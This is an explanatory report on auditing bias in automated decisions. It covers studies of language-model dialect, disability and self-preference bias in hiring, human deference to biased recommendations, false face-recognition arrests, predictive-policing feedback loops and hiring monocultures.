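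The basic finding has held up in newer models. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models from nine organizations in the US, Europe and China. All 19 rated writers of African American English as less hireable, 14 of them significantly so, and all 19 rated the writing as significantly less professional in tone. *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026) ran a much smaller test, with 15 pairs of sentences. Claude Haiku assigned speakers of African American English to the job of janitor 14 times and software engineer once, while it assigned speakers of standard English to janitor 8 times and software engineer 7 times.

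Comparing candidates side by side can make dialect bias worse. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets on traits such as intelligence and politeness. The gap in ratings between dialects was larger when the models saw both versions of a tweet together, although some other Llama models did not consistently show this. Naming the dialect in the prompt increased the bias further, whereas Hofmann and colleagues had found positive stereotypes when they named the racial group. Both results could be right if developers have trained models to be careful about race but not about the name of a dialect.

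Few people write job applications the way they write tweets, so these experiments probably overstate the effect on résumé screening. They matter more for tools that score chat messages, interview transcripts or complaints. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) shows how to build a more realistic test from complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Two models, instructed to preserve every fact, rewrote each complaint in 36 styles to suggest different ages, places, levels of education and incomes. Auditors who use this method still have to check the rewrites, because if one leaves out a fact, the resulting difference in judgment can be mistaken for prejudice.

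### Disability and age

Application forms often ask about disability, and an employer may pass the answer to the model with the rest of the application. Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, compared candidates who were identical except for that answer. Models consistently favored candidates who said they had no disability, even over those who declined to say. A firm can avoid this problem by leaving the answer out of the prompt, but other parts of the résumé may still reveal a disability.

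There is less evidence on age, even though age is central to the Workday case. *BiasLab* (2026) asked ten models to rate their agreement with the statement that organizations benefit more from hiring younger workers than older ones, and with the reverse statement. Nine slightly favored older workers. A model's answers to such general statements may not match how it treats a résumé that shows a graduation year, just as models described African Americans positively but marked down their dialect. *BiasLab* also cites an earlier finding that ChatGPT rated older men as more qualified but portrayed women as younger and less experienced, so a test of age alone could miss a disadvantage for older women.

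### Models that prefer their own writing

Employers now use language models to judge résumés that applicants wrote with language models. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés that people had written before these tools were common and had several models produce their own versions. Most models strongly preferred their own version to the human one, even after the researchers controlled for quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own résumés.

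In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had eleven models write cover letters and nine of them score the letters. The evaluators largely agreed on which models wrote best. Small models that run free on a laptop ranked last, which puts applicants who can't pay for a better one at a disadvantage. The top-ranked model's average advantage shrank by about three-quarters when evaluators could also see the résumé. Some models still preferred their own letters, but Claude Haiku 4.5 showed essentially no such preference. In the worst combination of models, about two of 25 strong candidates lost their places to weaker ones.

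Self-preference becomes discrimination in the legal sense only if protected groups use different tools. Suppose an ordinary applicant has a 10% chance of making the shortlist and an applicant who uses the favored model has a 16% chance, the top of the range Xu and colleagues found. If 60% of group A and 40% of group B use that model, 13.6% of group A and 12.4% of group B make the shortlist. The ratio is 0.91, so even a strong self-preference would satisfy the four-fifths rule here. The self-preference would do more harm to individuals who get no help from AI.

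### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they tested different models, but results also vary for the same model. GPT-4o-mini slightly favored Black names and women in the callback test. It gave higher salaries to the male résumés in the study by Keita and colleagues, mainly because of their wording, and it rated African American English less favorably than standard English in the study by Kondapally and colleagues. These findings are compatible because the studies measured responses to different cues. A model can favor Black names and still penalize a dialect that many Black people speak.

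A cue may also fail to convey what the researcher intended. Keita and colleagues asked models to identify the group each version represented. The models were right almost every time for the Black, Asian, Arab and Hispanic versions, but only 8% of the time for the white versions. Part of any gap between Black and white versions in that study may therefore come from comparing a stated background with an unclear one.

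Yes-or-no decisions can miss a difference that shows up in scores. When Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, MiniMax-M3 lowered its average score from 72 to 59.5 out of 100. But when they asked for a yes-or-no decision, it shortlisted every version. If a yes-or-no question doesn't register missing qualifications, it could easily miss a small bias too.

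Faulty test materials can make a model look more biased than it is. In a side experiment, Vohra and Ravikiran found a penalty of 0.32 rating points for Black names, but they had mistakenly assigned those names to weaker applications. When they compared the same applications under both sets of names, the penalty fell to 0.01.

### What a null result shows about a product

If a vendor reports that its product passed a paired test, the first question is how many pairs it used. Suppose it tested 500 pairs on a model exactly as biased as GPT-3.5-turbo. About 20 pairs would favor the white name and 9 would favor the Black name. McNemar's statistic would be (11 − 1)²/29, or 3.4, which is below the significance threshold of 3.84, so the vendor could truthfully report no significant bias. Reporting the confidence interval would be more useful because it shows how large a bias the test could have missed.

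When a large test finds no bias, that is good evidence about the cue, prompt and model version tested. The result may not hold if a customer adds a company description, asks for the top 10% or switches to a newer model. OpenAI has already retired GPT-3.5, the model with the clearest bias against Black names. The vendor should therefore repeat the test with each customer's prompt and after every update.

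Individual scores can also differ widely when the average shows no effect. Roy and colleagues found no significant overall effect of surnames associated with India's constitutionally protected Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes. Yet DeepSeek scored one version of a surgeon's résumé at 30 under the name Rahul Damor, whose surname is in that group, and 70 under Rahul Tiwari. The researchers picked out such cases afterward from a great many scores, and some favored the surname from the protected group, so they aren't evidence of caste bias. But they suggest that the score is too unstable to decide anyone's application.

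Even a model that gets a perfect result on a paired test still needs most of the earlier checks. The test holds qualifications constant, so it can't detect a disparity that comes from a proxy input such as employment gaps. It also measures only the model's answer, and in many companies a recruiter still decides what to do with that answer.

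## Checking how people act on the output

Organizations accused of using a biased model often answer that a person makes the final decision, but that person can pass on the model's bias unchanged, or create a disparity when acting on the output of an unbiased model. In hiring, a person usually does make the final decision. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 figure that only 21% of companies reject applicants without human review.

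Suppose Dolores Quinn's bank repairs its model. The model is now equally accurate for both groups and recommends refusing 300 of every 1,000 applicants in each. Loan officers overrule 60 of those refusals in group A and 15 in group B. Some of the applicants who are still refused then appeal, and 40 succeed in group A but only 5 in group B, where fewer people can take a day off work to bring in documents.

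| Refused, per 1,000 applicants | Group A | Group B | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's recommendation | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| After officers' overrides | 240 | 285 | 4.5 |
| After appeals | 200 | 280 | 8 |

Testing the model would reveal none of this gap. Selective overriding caused 4.5 points of it, and unequal success in contesting a refusal caused the other 3.5. If the officers had deferred to the model, the 4.5 points would not have arisen. But if the model had recommended refusing 300 people in group A and 380 in group B, deferring to it would have passed on the whole 8-point gap. The bank needs to know whether the gap comes from the model's recommendations or from how officers override them before it tells staff to defer to the model more often or less often.

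### Deferring to a biased recommendation

Wilson and colleagues measured deference in an online experiment with 528 people in the US. Participants read a job description and five résumés, and had four minutes to choose three candidates to interview. Four of the candidates were similarly qualified men, two of them white and two Asian, Black or Hispanic. The fifth résumé was for a different job. Anyone who picked three of the four qualified candidates had to choose more from one group, and the researchers recorded which group that was.

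Participants chose once without AI and then with simulated AI recommendations. The "moderate" bias approximated the racial preferences of three real language models. The "severe" bias recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. These are the estimated results for high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner:

| Recommendations | How often the AI favored white candidates | How often people did |
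|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias toward white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias toward the other group | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias toward white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severe bias toward the other group | 0% | 9% |

The 90% figure sounds more extreme than the outcome was, because a participant who favored white candidates still picked one candidate from the other group. It corresponds to interviews for 95% of the white candidates and 55% of the others, a selection-rate ratio of 0.58. Under the moderate bias toward white candidates, the ratio was 0.71, which would still fail the four-fifths rule. Without AI, participants selected the two groups at equal rates.

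Participants who rated the AI's recommendations as poor were still influenced by them. Severe bias against white candidates made these participants about 45% less likely to favor white candidates for high-status jobs. Taking a test of unconscious bias beforehand shifted choices by about 13% toward candidates who didn't fit the racial stereotype of the job, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

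The experiment made it easy to defer to the AI. The qualified candidates were about equally good, so participants lost nothing by following it, and they had roughly a minute for each qualified résumé. Recruiters who will have to work with the person they choose may defer less. But the results also leave out some of the most careless reviewing, because the researchers dropped the 15% of trials in which participants picked the unqualified candidate.

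### Overrides that go up for one group and down for another

In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and Chen studied how people use risk scores for defendants awaiting trial. Their model used age, type of offense and criminal history, but not race or sex, and was about as accurate as COMPAS. They recruited 554 people online, and each estimated how likely 25 defendants were to be rearrested or miss court. Everyone saw a short profile of each defendant, including race, and 304 people also saw the model's score.

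The researchers calculated how strongly the score influenced the estimates for each defendant:

influence = (*t* − *c*)/(*r* − *c*)

Here *r* is the score, *t* is the average estimate from people who saw it, and *c* is the average from people who didn't. If people estimate 30% unaided, the score is 40%, and people who see it say 36%, the influence is 0.6. When the score was lower than the unaided estimate, its influence was about 0.6 for both races. When the score was higher, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white ones, so participants accepted a higher score more readily when the defendant was Black.

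Their departures from the score also differed by race:

| Estimate compared with the score | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 40.8% | 40.8% |
| Higher | 30.0% | 22.0% |
| Lower | 29.2% | 37.2% |

The disparity appears only when an auditor counts upward and downward overrides separately, because people overrode the score 59.2% of the time for both groups.

Race itself had no significant effect on these overrides once Green and Chen accounted for the defendants' other characteristics. Participants added risk for prior arrests, convictions and missed court dates, which were more common among the Black defendants. The model had already used those facts, so participants were counting them twice. Double counting can't be the whole explanation, because race did directly affect how much a higher score influenced participants.

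The participants were members of the public rather than judges, and the effects were small. Their overrides raised predicted risk by an average of 2.4 percentage points for Black defendants and lowered it by 0.2 for white defendants. Seeing the score made people more accurate about both groups and cut their false positive rate from 17.7% to 14.8%. But the model alone would have had a rate of 10.1%, so their review made its predictions worse. Participants were also bad at judging when to rely on the model. Those who were more confident did worse, and participants' ratings of the model's accuracy were unrelated to its actual accuracy.

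### Kentucky judges and bail recommendations

Evidence about real judges comes from Kentucky, where judges setting bail could already see each defendant's predicted risk. In June 2011, a new law added a recommendation not to require money bail from anyone at low or moderate risk. High-risk defendants got no recommendation, so they can serve as a comparison group. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) used this change to study about 142,000 cases.

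Before the law, judges granted bail without money to 31% of white defendants and 30% of Black defendants. Among defendants at low or moderate risk, the recommendation raised that rate by 17.5 points for white defendants but only 9.4 points for Black defendants. If judges had always followed it, the overall racial gap would have been 3.3 points instead of the actual 9.3. Some gap would have remained because Black defendants had higher risk scores on average. Unlike in the hiring experiment, following the recommendation more often would have reduced the disparity.

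Most of the racial difference arose because judges who saw more Black defendants followed the recommendation less often, rather than because individual judges treated Black and white defendants differently. When Albright allowed for each judge's own response to the law, the difference shrank by 75% and was no longer significant.

An invented example shows how this creates a gap. One judge hears 900 white and 100 Black defendants and grants lenient bail to half of each group. Another judge, in a different county, hears 500 of each and grants it to 30% of each group. Across both counties, 43% of white defendants and 33% of Black defendants get lenient bail, a gap that an auditor would miss by checking each judge separately.

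Albright suggests that a recommendation shields elected judges from blame if someone they release commits a crime, and that judges may feel less protected in racially mixed places. The evidence for this is limited because the link between a judge's response and the share of Black defendants is no longer statistically significant after controlling for whether the county is rural. A later version of the paper, Albright (2025), notes that the law required judges to consider the risk levels, which some had apparently ignored, so the recommendation may not explain the whole change.

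The law also raised release rates less than its designers might have expected. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), full compliance would have raised the rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants by 37 points, but it rose by only 4, from 63% to 67%. Withdrawing the recommendation would probably narrow the racial gap, but Black defendants would lose the 9.4 points they gained. A better first step would be to find out why judges in some counties override the recommendation so often.

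### When reviewers do correct a model

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute notes that human discretion has corrected algorithmic bias in some settings, but judges using a risk tool in Virginia sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same score. In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, people corrected significantly only for severe bias, moving 9 to 15 points away from the AI's recommendations. They followed moderately biased recommendations almost exactly.

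This is probably because a reviewer can notice a system that recommends every white candidate and nobody else, while a moderate preference shows up only across many shortlists. Wilson and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people over-relied on AI less often when the task was easy. The doctors who reviewed Impact Pro's scores knew their patients but still corrected little of the racial bias, so having the right information isn't enough. Review seems most likely to help when a single case can reveal the error and the reviewer has independent evidence and time to look at it.

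### Arrests after false face matches

A face match should be one of the easier outputs to check, because an alibi or a phone record can show that it is wrong. Police need to check it because a gallery search ranks candidates by similarity. As CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) explains, someone always comes first, even when the right person isn't in the gallery. CaraComp sells face recognition software, yet it too describes a match as a lead rather than grounds for arrest.

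CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reported in June 2026 that over a dozen wrongful arrests had been linked to the technology. The best evidence of a racial pattern is an earlier count by the Federation of American Scientists, in which most of the people arrested were Black. That is a warning sign of a group disparity, and it is consistent with the higher false match rates for some groups. But a list of known cases can't show how large the disparity is, or whether it comes from the software, the make-up of the gallery or the officers. An investigator would need the number of searches by race, and the false matches that officers checked and discarded, to work that out.

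If the plaintiffs are right, recent cases show careless use of facial recognition, though no single arrest can show a disparity between groups. In *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, McConvey (2026) reports on a woman who spent six months in jail, suspected of bank thefts in North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. Her complaint alleges that police there treated a match as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest, without corroborating evidence. Fargo police, who face a $10 million suit, deny wrongdoing, according to CaraComp's *Facial Recognition False Arrest* (2026).

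In Jacksonville Beach, Florida, police arrested a man named Dillon in 2023 for allegedly trying to lure a child away from a McDonald's. He told them he had been more than 300 miles away. CBS News reports that the key evidence police used against his alibi was a software match, which they should have checked against the alibi. He was later cleared, and in June 2026 he joined a lawsuit by the American Civil Liberties Union, which argues that police let the software "stand in for an investigation".

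Officers in neighboring Jacksonville have made similar mistakes. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) attributes the arrests there to police treating candidate results as probable cause. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) reports that one man lost $45,000 and that a court ordered him separated from his daughter. A judge ordered his case expunged, but a police report that should have been removed was not. Jalil Richardson of Charlotte, North Carolina, says he lost his job, his home and custody of two children because of a misidentification, according to *North Carolina man says AI misidentification led to wrongful arrest* (Oladeji, 2026).

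False matches can harm one group more than another even when the error rates are equal. Suppose the software falsely matches 100 people in each of two groups, and police arrest them all. If 80 people in group A but only 40 in group B can quickly produce a lawyer and proof of where they were, 20 people in group A and 60 in group B stay in jail. The Florida cases show how badly a false match can harm someone, but not whether the harm falls more heavily on one race.

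A federal judge in Kentucky has found that a face recognition match alone doesn't justify an arrest. Police in Florence arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for check fraud in 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he wasn't at the bank when someone presented the check. He sued the detective, Ryan Kilmer, who denies wrongdoing. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes Judge S. Chad Meredith's finding that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". On November 6, 2026, Meredith let the case proceed and refused, at this stage, to give Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they broke clearly established law.

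The ruling concerns missing evidence, not race, and the court has not yet decided what happened. Osorio alleges in his complaint that department policy already treated matches only as leads. If so, a written rule didn't stop officers from deferring to the match, and the threat of personal liability may work better. Meredith also saw good reason to think that no warrant would have been issued if Kilmer had fully explained how he identified Osorio. A department could therefore require every warrant application to disclose the match and list the other evidence. Guariglia (2025), in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, goes further, arguing that police use of the technology is too dangerous even if it is fully accurate. The arrests support the claim that greater accuracy won't prevent careless use, but they don't show that a strict corroboration rule would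 fail.

### The UK's welfare review model

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that picks claims for review in Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. The department says that staff will make all the decisions, and researchers warn that some claimants could be at a disadvantage, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

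Even impartial staff can't correct an unequal selection, because they see only the claims the model selects. Suppose overpayments are equally common in two groups of 10,000 claimants, and the model selects 200 claims from group A and 600 from group B. If staff judge every claim correctly and find an overpayment in a quarter of each group's reviews, 150 people in group B have to repay money, compared with 50 in group A. Another 450 people in group B are reviewed even though they weren't overpaid, compared with 150 in group A.

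In October 2026 a member of Parliament asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation since 2023, how many referrals were upheld, and what the rates were by protected characteristic. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave no rates and said the department doesn't use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". The department could still be using a model to select claims for a review that might later lead to an investigation, so the reply doesn't settle whether the selection is fair.

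To find out, an auditor would need these records for each claim, along with the claimant's group where the law allows the department to hold it:

| Record | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|
| The score and recommendation, and exactly what staff saw | Whether staff treat claimants with the same score alike |
| The decision, who made it and how long it took | Whether staff defer to the model, and whether offices differ |
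| Each override, its direction and the reason given at the time | Whether staff excuse one group more often, or count facts the model has already used |
| Evidence gathered apart from the model's output | Whether anything else supported the decision |
| Payments stopped, money reclaimed and time until the case closed | Whether the same flag costs one group more |
| Appeals, their results and how long they took | Whether one group contests wrong decisions less often or less successfully |

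If few people in a group appeal, the decisions may have been right, or the claimants may not have known how to challenge them. To find out which, the auditor can have staff who did not make the original decisions re-examine a random sample of those that nobody appealed.

The department could also hide the score from staff in a random share of reviews, much as Green and Chen did with their participants. If staff find more overpayments in high-scoring cases when they can see the score, the auditor can check whether the extra findings are correct.

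## Checking effects over time and across organisations

Each check so far has examined one system in one organisation over one period. A bias that looks minor in such a check can still grow after deployment. In a feedback loop, a system's decisions shape the data that the organisation later uses to train or judge it. In a monoculture, many organisations rely on the same or similar models, so they all reject the same people.

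### A feedback loop in two districts

Suppose Eastside and Westside have equal crime, but past patrols recorded 60 crimes in Eastside and 40 in Westside. Each month the police send all their patrols to the district with more recorded crime. The patrols record 20 crimes there, and nobody records any in the other district.

| Month | Patrols go to | Eastside records | Westside records | Eastside's share |
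|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 1 | Eastside | 80 | 40 | 67% |
| 2 | Eastside | 100 | 40 | 71% |
| 3 | Eastside | 120 | 40 | 75% |
| 10 | Eastside | 260 | 40 | 87% |

If an auditor compared each forecast with the next month's police records, the forecast would always appear right, because the police use it to decide where to patrol and only record crime there.

How the bias changes over time depends on how the police use the records. If they split patrols in proportion to the records, they would find 12 crimes a month in Eastside and 8 in Westside, and Eastside's share would stay at 60%. If they split patrols equally, they would find 10 in each, and the share would fall to 53% after ten months.

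In lending, the feedback loop can preserve an error instead of enlarging it. Dolores Quinn's bank overestimates the risk of applicants like her and refuses them, so it never sees the repayments that would correct its estimate. This is the selective labels problem, and it recurs each time the model is retrained. If the bank had underestimated their risk, it would have made the loans, and the defaults would soon have exposed the error. Mistakes against a group can therefore last much longer than mistakes in its favor.

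### The urn model

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyzes the policing loop mathematically. In the model, one officer covers districts A and B, and an urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, colored by district. Each day the officer draws a ball, patrols the matching district and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, they add another ball of the same color.

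When the districts have equal crime, the share of A's balls settles at a random value rather than at 50%. That value is drawn from a beta distribution that depends only on how many balls of each color the urn held at the start. If 60 of the first 100 balls are A's, the final share averages 60% and is typically within about 5 points of that.

When crime rates differ even slightly, the result is more extreme. Suppose a patrol finds a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B. With *a* balls for A and *b* for B, the chance that the next new ball is for A is:

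10*a*/(10*a* + 11*b*)

If *a* and *b* are both 50, this is 47.6%, which is less than A's current share of 50%. A's share therefore tends to fall, which makes the officer less likely to visit A. In the long run the officer goes only to B, although a fair split would send 52.4% of patrols there.

But the long-run outcome can take a very long time to appear. Starting from 50 balls of each color, the urn would need about 100,000 balls for B before they outnumbered A's by two to one. Systems that discard old records can shift faster. Ensign and colleagues simulated such a system using estimates of drug crime in two parts of Oakland, California, and gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing every round. The area with more estimated drug crime should have received 56.7% of patrols, but over 1,000 simulated days its share moved toward 100%.

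Crime reports from residents weaken the loop, because they don't depend on where officers go. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, the researchers' formula sends 53.6% of patrols to B in the 10% and 11% example, which is close to fair. But this assumes that residents of both districts are equally likely to report crime. The researchers also simulated PredPol, a commercial program that forecasts crime with a method developed for earthquake aftershocks. It remained prone to runaway feedback even with many reported crimes in its data.

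Their correction discards discovered crimes more often in places that police visit more. Suppose officers spend 90 days in area A and 10 in area B, and find a crime on one day in five in each. They record 18 crimes in A and 2 in B. Keeping 10% of A's records and 90% of B's leaves an average of 1.8 for each. With this change, the simulated PredPol forecasts fluctuated around the correct ratio.

The correction works only if police keep good records of where they patrol and sometimes visit every district. In the Eastside example, there are no new records from Westside. The correction also can't account for unequal reporting by residents, or for officers who record the same behavior in one district and ignore it in another.

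### The Oakland simulation

*To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) applied PredPol's published algorithm to Oakland's police records of drug crime. Some largely non-white, low-income neighborhoods had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas, although estimates from a national health survey suggested drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents.

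That result shows that the algorithm reproduced a disparity in the records it used. To test for a feedback loop, Lum and Isaac assumed police would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added the extra crimes to the data for later forecasts. Those forecasts increasingly concentrated crime in the places the algorithm had already targeted.

Critics objected that PredPol doesn't forecast drug crime and that people don't always use drugs at home, where the survey estimates place drug use. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum answers that the study used drug crime because a health survey offered an independent comparison, and that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. These answers are reasonable for a demonstration of how a loop can arise, but they don't show that PredPol created one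 when police used it to forecast burglary.

### What happened when police used the forecasts

The best field experiment on predictive policing ran in three Los Angeles police divisions from 2011 to 2013, and Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) analyzed it in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* Each day, officers received a map of 20 small areas to patrol, made by either an algorithm or a human analyst, chosen at random. The ethnic mix of the people they arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. Officers made about twice as many arrests inside the marked areas on algorithm days, but no more arrests per crime.

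This is good evidence that the algorithm did not immediately make arrests more unequal than the analysts' maps did, but it is weak evidence about feedback loops. The algorithm used data on burglaries and car thefts, which victims usually report themselves, so the urn model would predict only a weak loop. The trial also switched between maps from day to day instead of following each method over years. It can't show whether both maps led to biased arrests. PredPol's founders conducted this research, according to The Markup (2021), so they had an interest in the result.

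The Markup examined more than 5.9 million real PredPol forecasts for 38 US cities and counties. The most-targeted neighborhoods had larger shares of Black and Latino residents than their jurisdictions as a whole, and the pattern resembled existing arrest disparities. But in the 11 departments that supplied arrest data, arrest rates in the targeted areas were the same whether or not PredPol had forecast a crime that day. Either officers often ignored the forecasts, or following them did not produce more arrests. Either way, a feedback loop based on arrests seems to lack a step it needs, although almost no department would show how its officers had responded to the forecasts.

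Replacing the software with older methods may not remove the problem. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore. Traditional hot spots policing, which sends officers to places with many past crimes, was less fair and less accurate on average than predictive policing, but its bias grew more slowly. In some versions, the feedback loop sent too many officers to white neighborhoods, so an investigator can't assume which group a loop will harm.

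Semsar and colleagues also describe a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and others that used only crimes reported by victims. The simulation forecast too few hot spots in districts where victims seldom went to the police. Relying on residents' reports can therefore weaken a feedback loop but leave a different bias in place.

Together, these studies give good reason to think that crime forecasts reproduce uneven records. None of the field studies followed a deployed system through repeated retraining, so they don't establish how often runaway loops happen in practice. A police force could find out by sending a small random share of patrols to places the system did not choose and comparing what officers find there with the system's forecasts.

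### People who learn a model's bias

A feedback loop can also pass through the people who use a system. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) tested this in experiments with 1,401 participants. In one, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Half the groups were sadder, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image model trained on their answers did so 65% of the time.

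Another 50 people then did the task, giving their own answer each time before the model's was shown, so they couldn't copy it. Before they had seen any of the model's answers, they said "more sad" 49.9% of the time. This rose to 56.3% on average while they worked with the model, and to 61.4% in the last block. People who saw other participants' answers instead showed no significant change. They changed their minds in 11% of disagreements, compared with 33% for people who disagreed with the model.

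The model amplified the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. When the researchers trained it on nearly perfect answers with a 3-point bias toward "sad", it reproduced that bias, but when the answers were random with the same bias, it output "more sad" every time. This is the same forced-choice problem as in the cooking pictures.

The researchers found a smaller effect with a real product. They asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for pictures of financial managers, and 85% of the results showed white men. In an experiment with 100 participants, people who saw these pictures picked a white man as the probable financial manager 38% of the time, up from 32% before. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no such change.

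The researchers did not test how long these effects last, and they did not train a new model on the altered judgments, which would have completed the loop. They also found that working with an accurate algorithm made people more accurate. Investigators should measure the human baseline before staff start using a model. If recruiters have already adopted the model's preferences, a later comparison could make the model look no worse than the recruiters.

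### Models that learn from earlier models

Organizations can create a feedback loop without people by training a new model on an old model's output. If a company trained a second model on the face model's answers, the second model would probably copy the 65% without increasing it much, because those answers are more consistent than the human ones. The harm would be that the company has now recorded the first model's error as the truth.

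A generator that underrepresents a group can make the problem worse with each version. Suppose 40% of real pictures of scientists show women, and every version of an image generator draws women four-fifths as often as its training pictures do:

| Version | Trained only on the previous version's pictures | Trained half on those and half on real pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (real pictures only) | 32% | 32% |
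| 2 | 26% | 29% |
| 3 | 20% | 28% |
| 4 | 16% | 27% |

Adding real pictures stops the decline at about 27% but doesn't bring the share back to 40%. Glickman and Sharot cite an estimate that 15 billion AI-generated images circulate online, so developers who collect pictures from the web may not know which column describes their product. Recording which training examples came from a model would help an investigator find out which column applies.

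### When every employer uses the same score

Suppose ten employers each reject half of their applicants. If they decide independently, someone who applies to all ten has a 1 in 1,024 chance (0.5¹⁰) of being rejected by every one. If they share one score and one cut-off, all ten reject the same half of the applicants. Each employer's rejection rate is 50% in both cases, so none could detect the difference from its own figures.

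A shared score also changes what a group disparity means for people's lives. Suppose each employer rejects 50% of group A and 60% of group B:

| Who rejects the applicant | Group A | Group B | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one employer | 50% | 60% | 10 |
| All ten, deciding independently | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.5 |
| All ten, sharing one score | 50% | 60% | 10 |

Group B passes at 80% of group A's rate at every employer, so each employer only just meets the four-fifths rule, whether or not they share a score. But when they share one, an extra tenth of group B is rejected by all of them.

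The excluded people may not share a protected characteristic. A model might reject applicants for something unrelated to the job, such as pausing too long in a test. The philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argued in 2022 that arbitrary decisions like this become a serious moral wrong when they deny someone opportunities across a whole field. If only one employer's model does this, the applicant can try another employer. Discrimination law offers little help if the people who pause too long come from all groups.

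*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that an applicant rejected by one firm won't necessarily be rejected by all. If firms hire in turn from a shared ranking, the top-ranked applicants leave the pool as they take jobs, so later firms hire people whom earlier ones passed over. If ten employers have one job each and 20 people apply, ten will miss out however the employers choose. With a stable shared score, though, the same ten are likely to miss out again next year. The objection to monoculture is therefore strongest for screening tools with a fixed cut-off, which can remove people before anyone ranks them.

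Sharing a model can also hurt employers. According to *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that firms using a common algorithm (a monoculture) may hire weaker applicants than firms using independent but less accurate methods. If a shared ranking wrongly puts a weak applicant second, the firm that chooses second will hire that person, but it might have avoided the mistake with its own ranking. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) reports that Peng and Garg found in 2024 that monoculture can help applicants identify viable matches, but makes outcomes much more variable for those at high risk.

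### One vendor and 156 employers

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens with a real product, using records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used the vendor pymetrics between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games, and models built for particular jobs compared their play with that of at least 50 current employees. On average, the models did not recommend 41.8% of applications, which usually meant that no person would consider them.

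Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If every position had independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, the figure would have been about 3%. Among those who applied to ten, 4% got no recommendation, compared with about 1 in 6,000 if decisions had been independent at that rate. The 4% comes from only 522 people, about 21 of whom were rejected by all ten, but for every number of applications they studied, the researchers found more people rejected everywhere than chance would produce. One likely reason is that pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days.

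Being rejected everywhere was rarer than the example of ten employers suggests. When the researchers had 495 models score 939 applicants, every applicant got at least 52 recommendations. An applicant would have needed to apply for about 25 related positions to bring the risk of being rejected for all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

Combining employers' data also hid racial disparities. Across all applications, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. But when the researchers checked each position separately, 10.6% of positions showed adverse impact on Black applicants, and those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. A vendor's overall audit therefore can't show that its product has no adverse impact at each employer that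 uses it.

Shared screening also affects how to interpret Derek Mobley's more than 100 rejections. The earlier estimate of their probability assumed that each application had an independent chance of success. If many employers relied on similar scores, one low score could explain a long run of rejections, whether or not that score was related to his race, age or disability.

### Do human employers share biases too?

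Bommasani and colleagues used the results of the paired test by Kline, Rose and Walters to check whether human recruiters also make correlated mistakes, as defenders of these tools can argue. Recruiters in many companies may, for example, distrust the same names or career gaps. However, the number of fictional applicants whom every employer rejected closely matched what independent decisions would produce.

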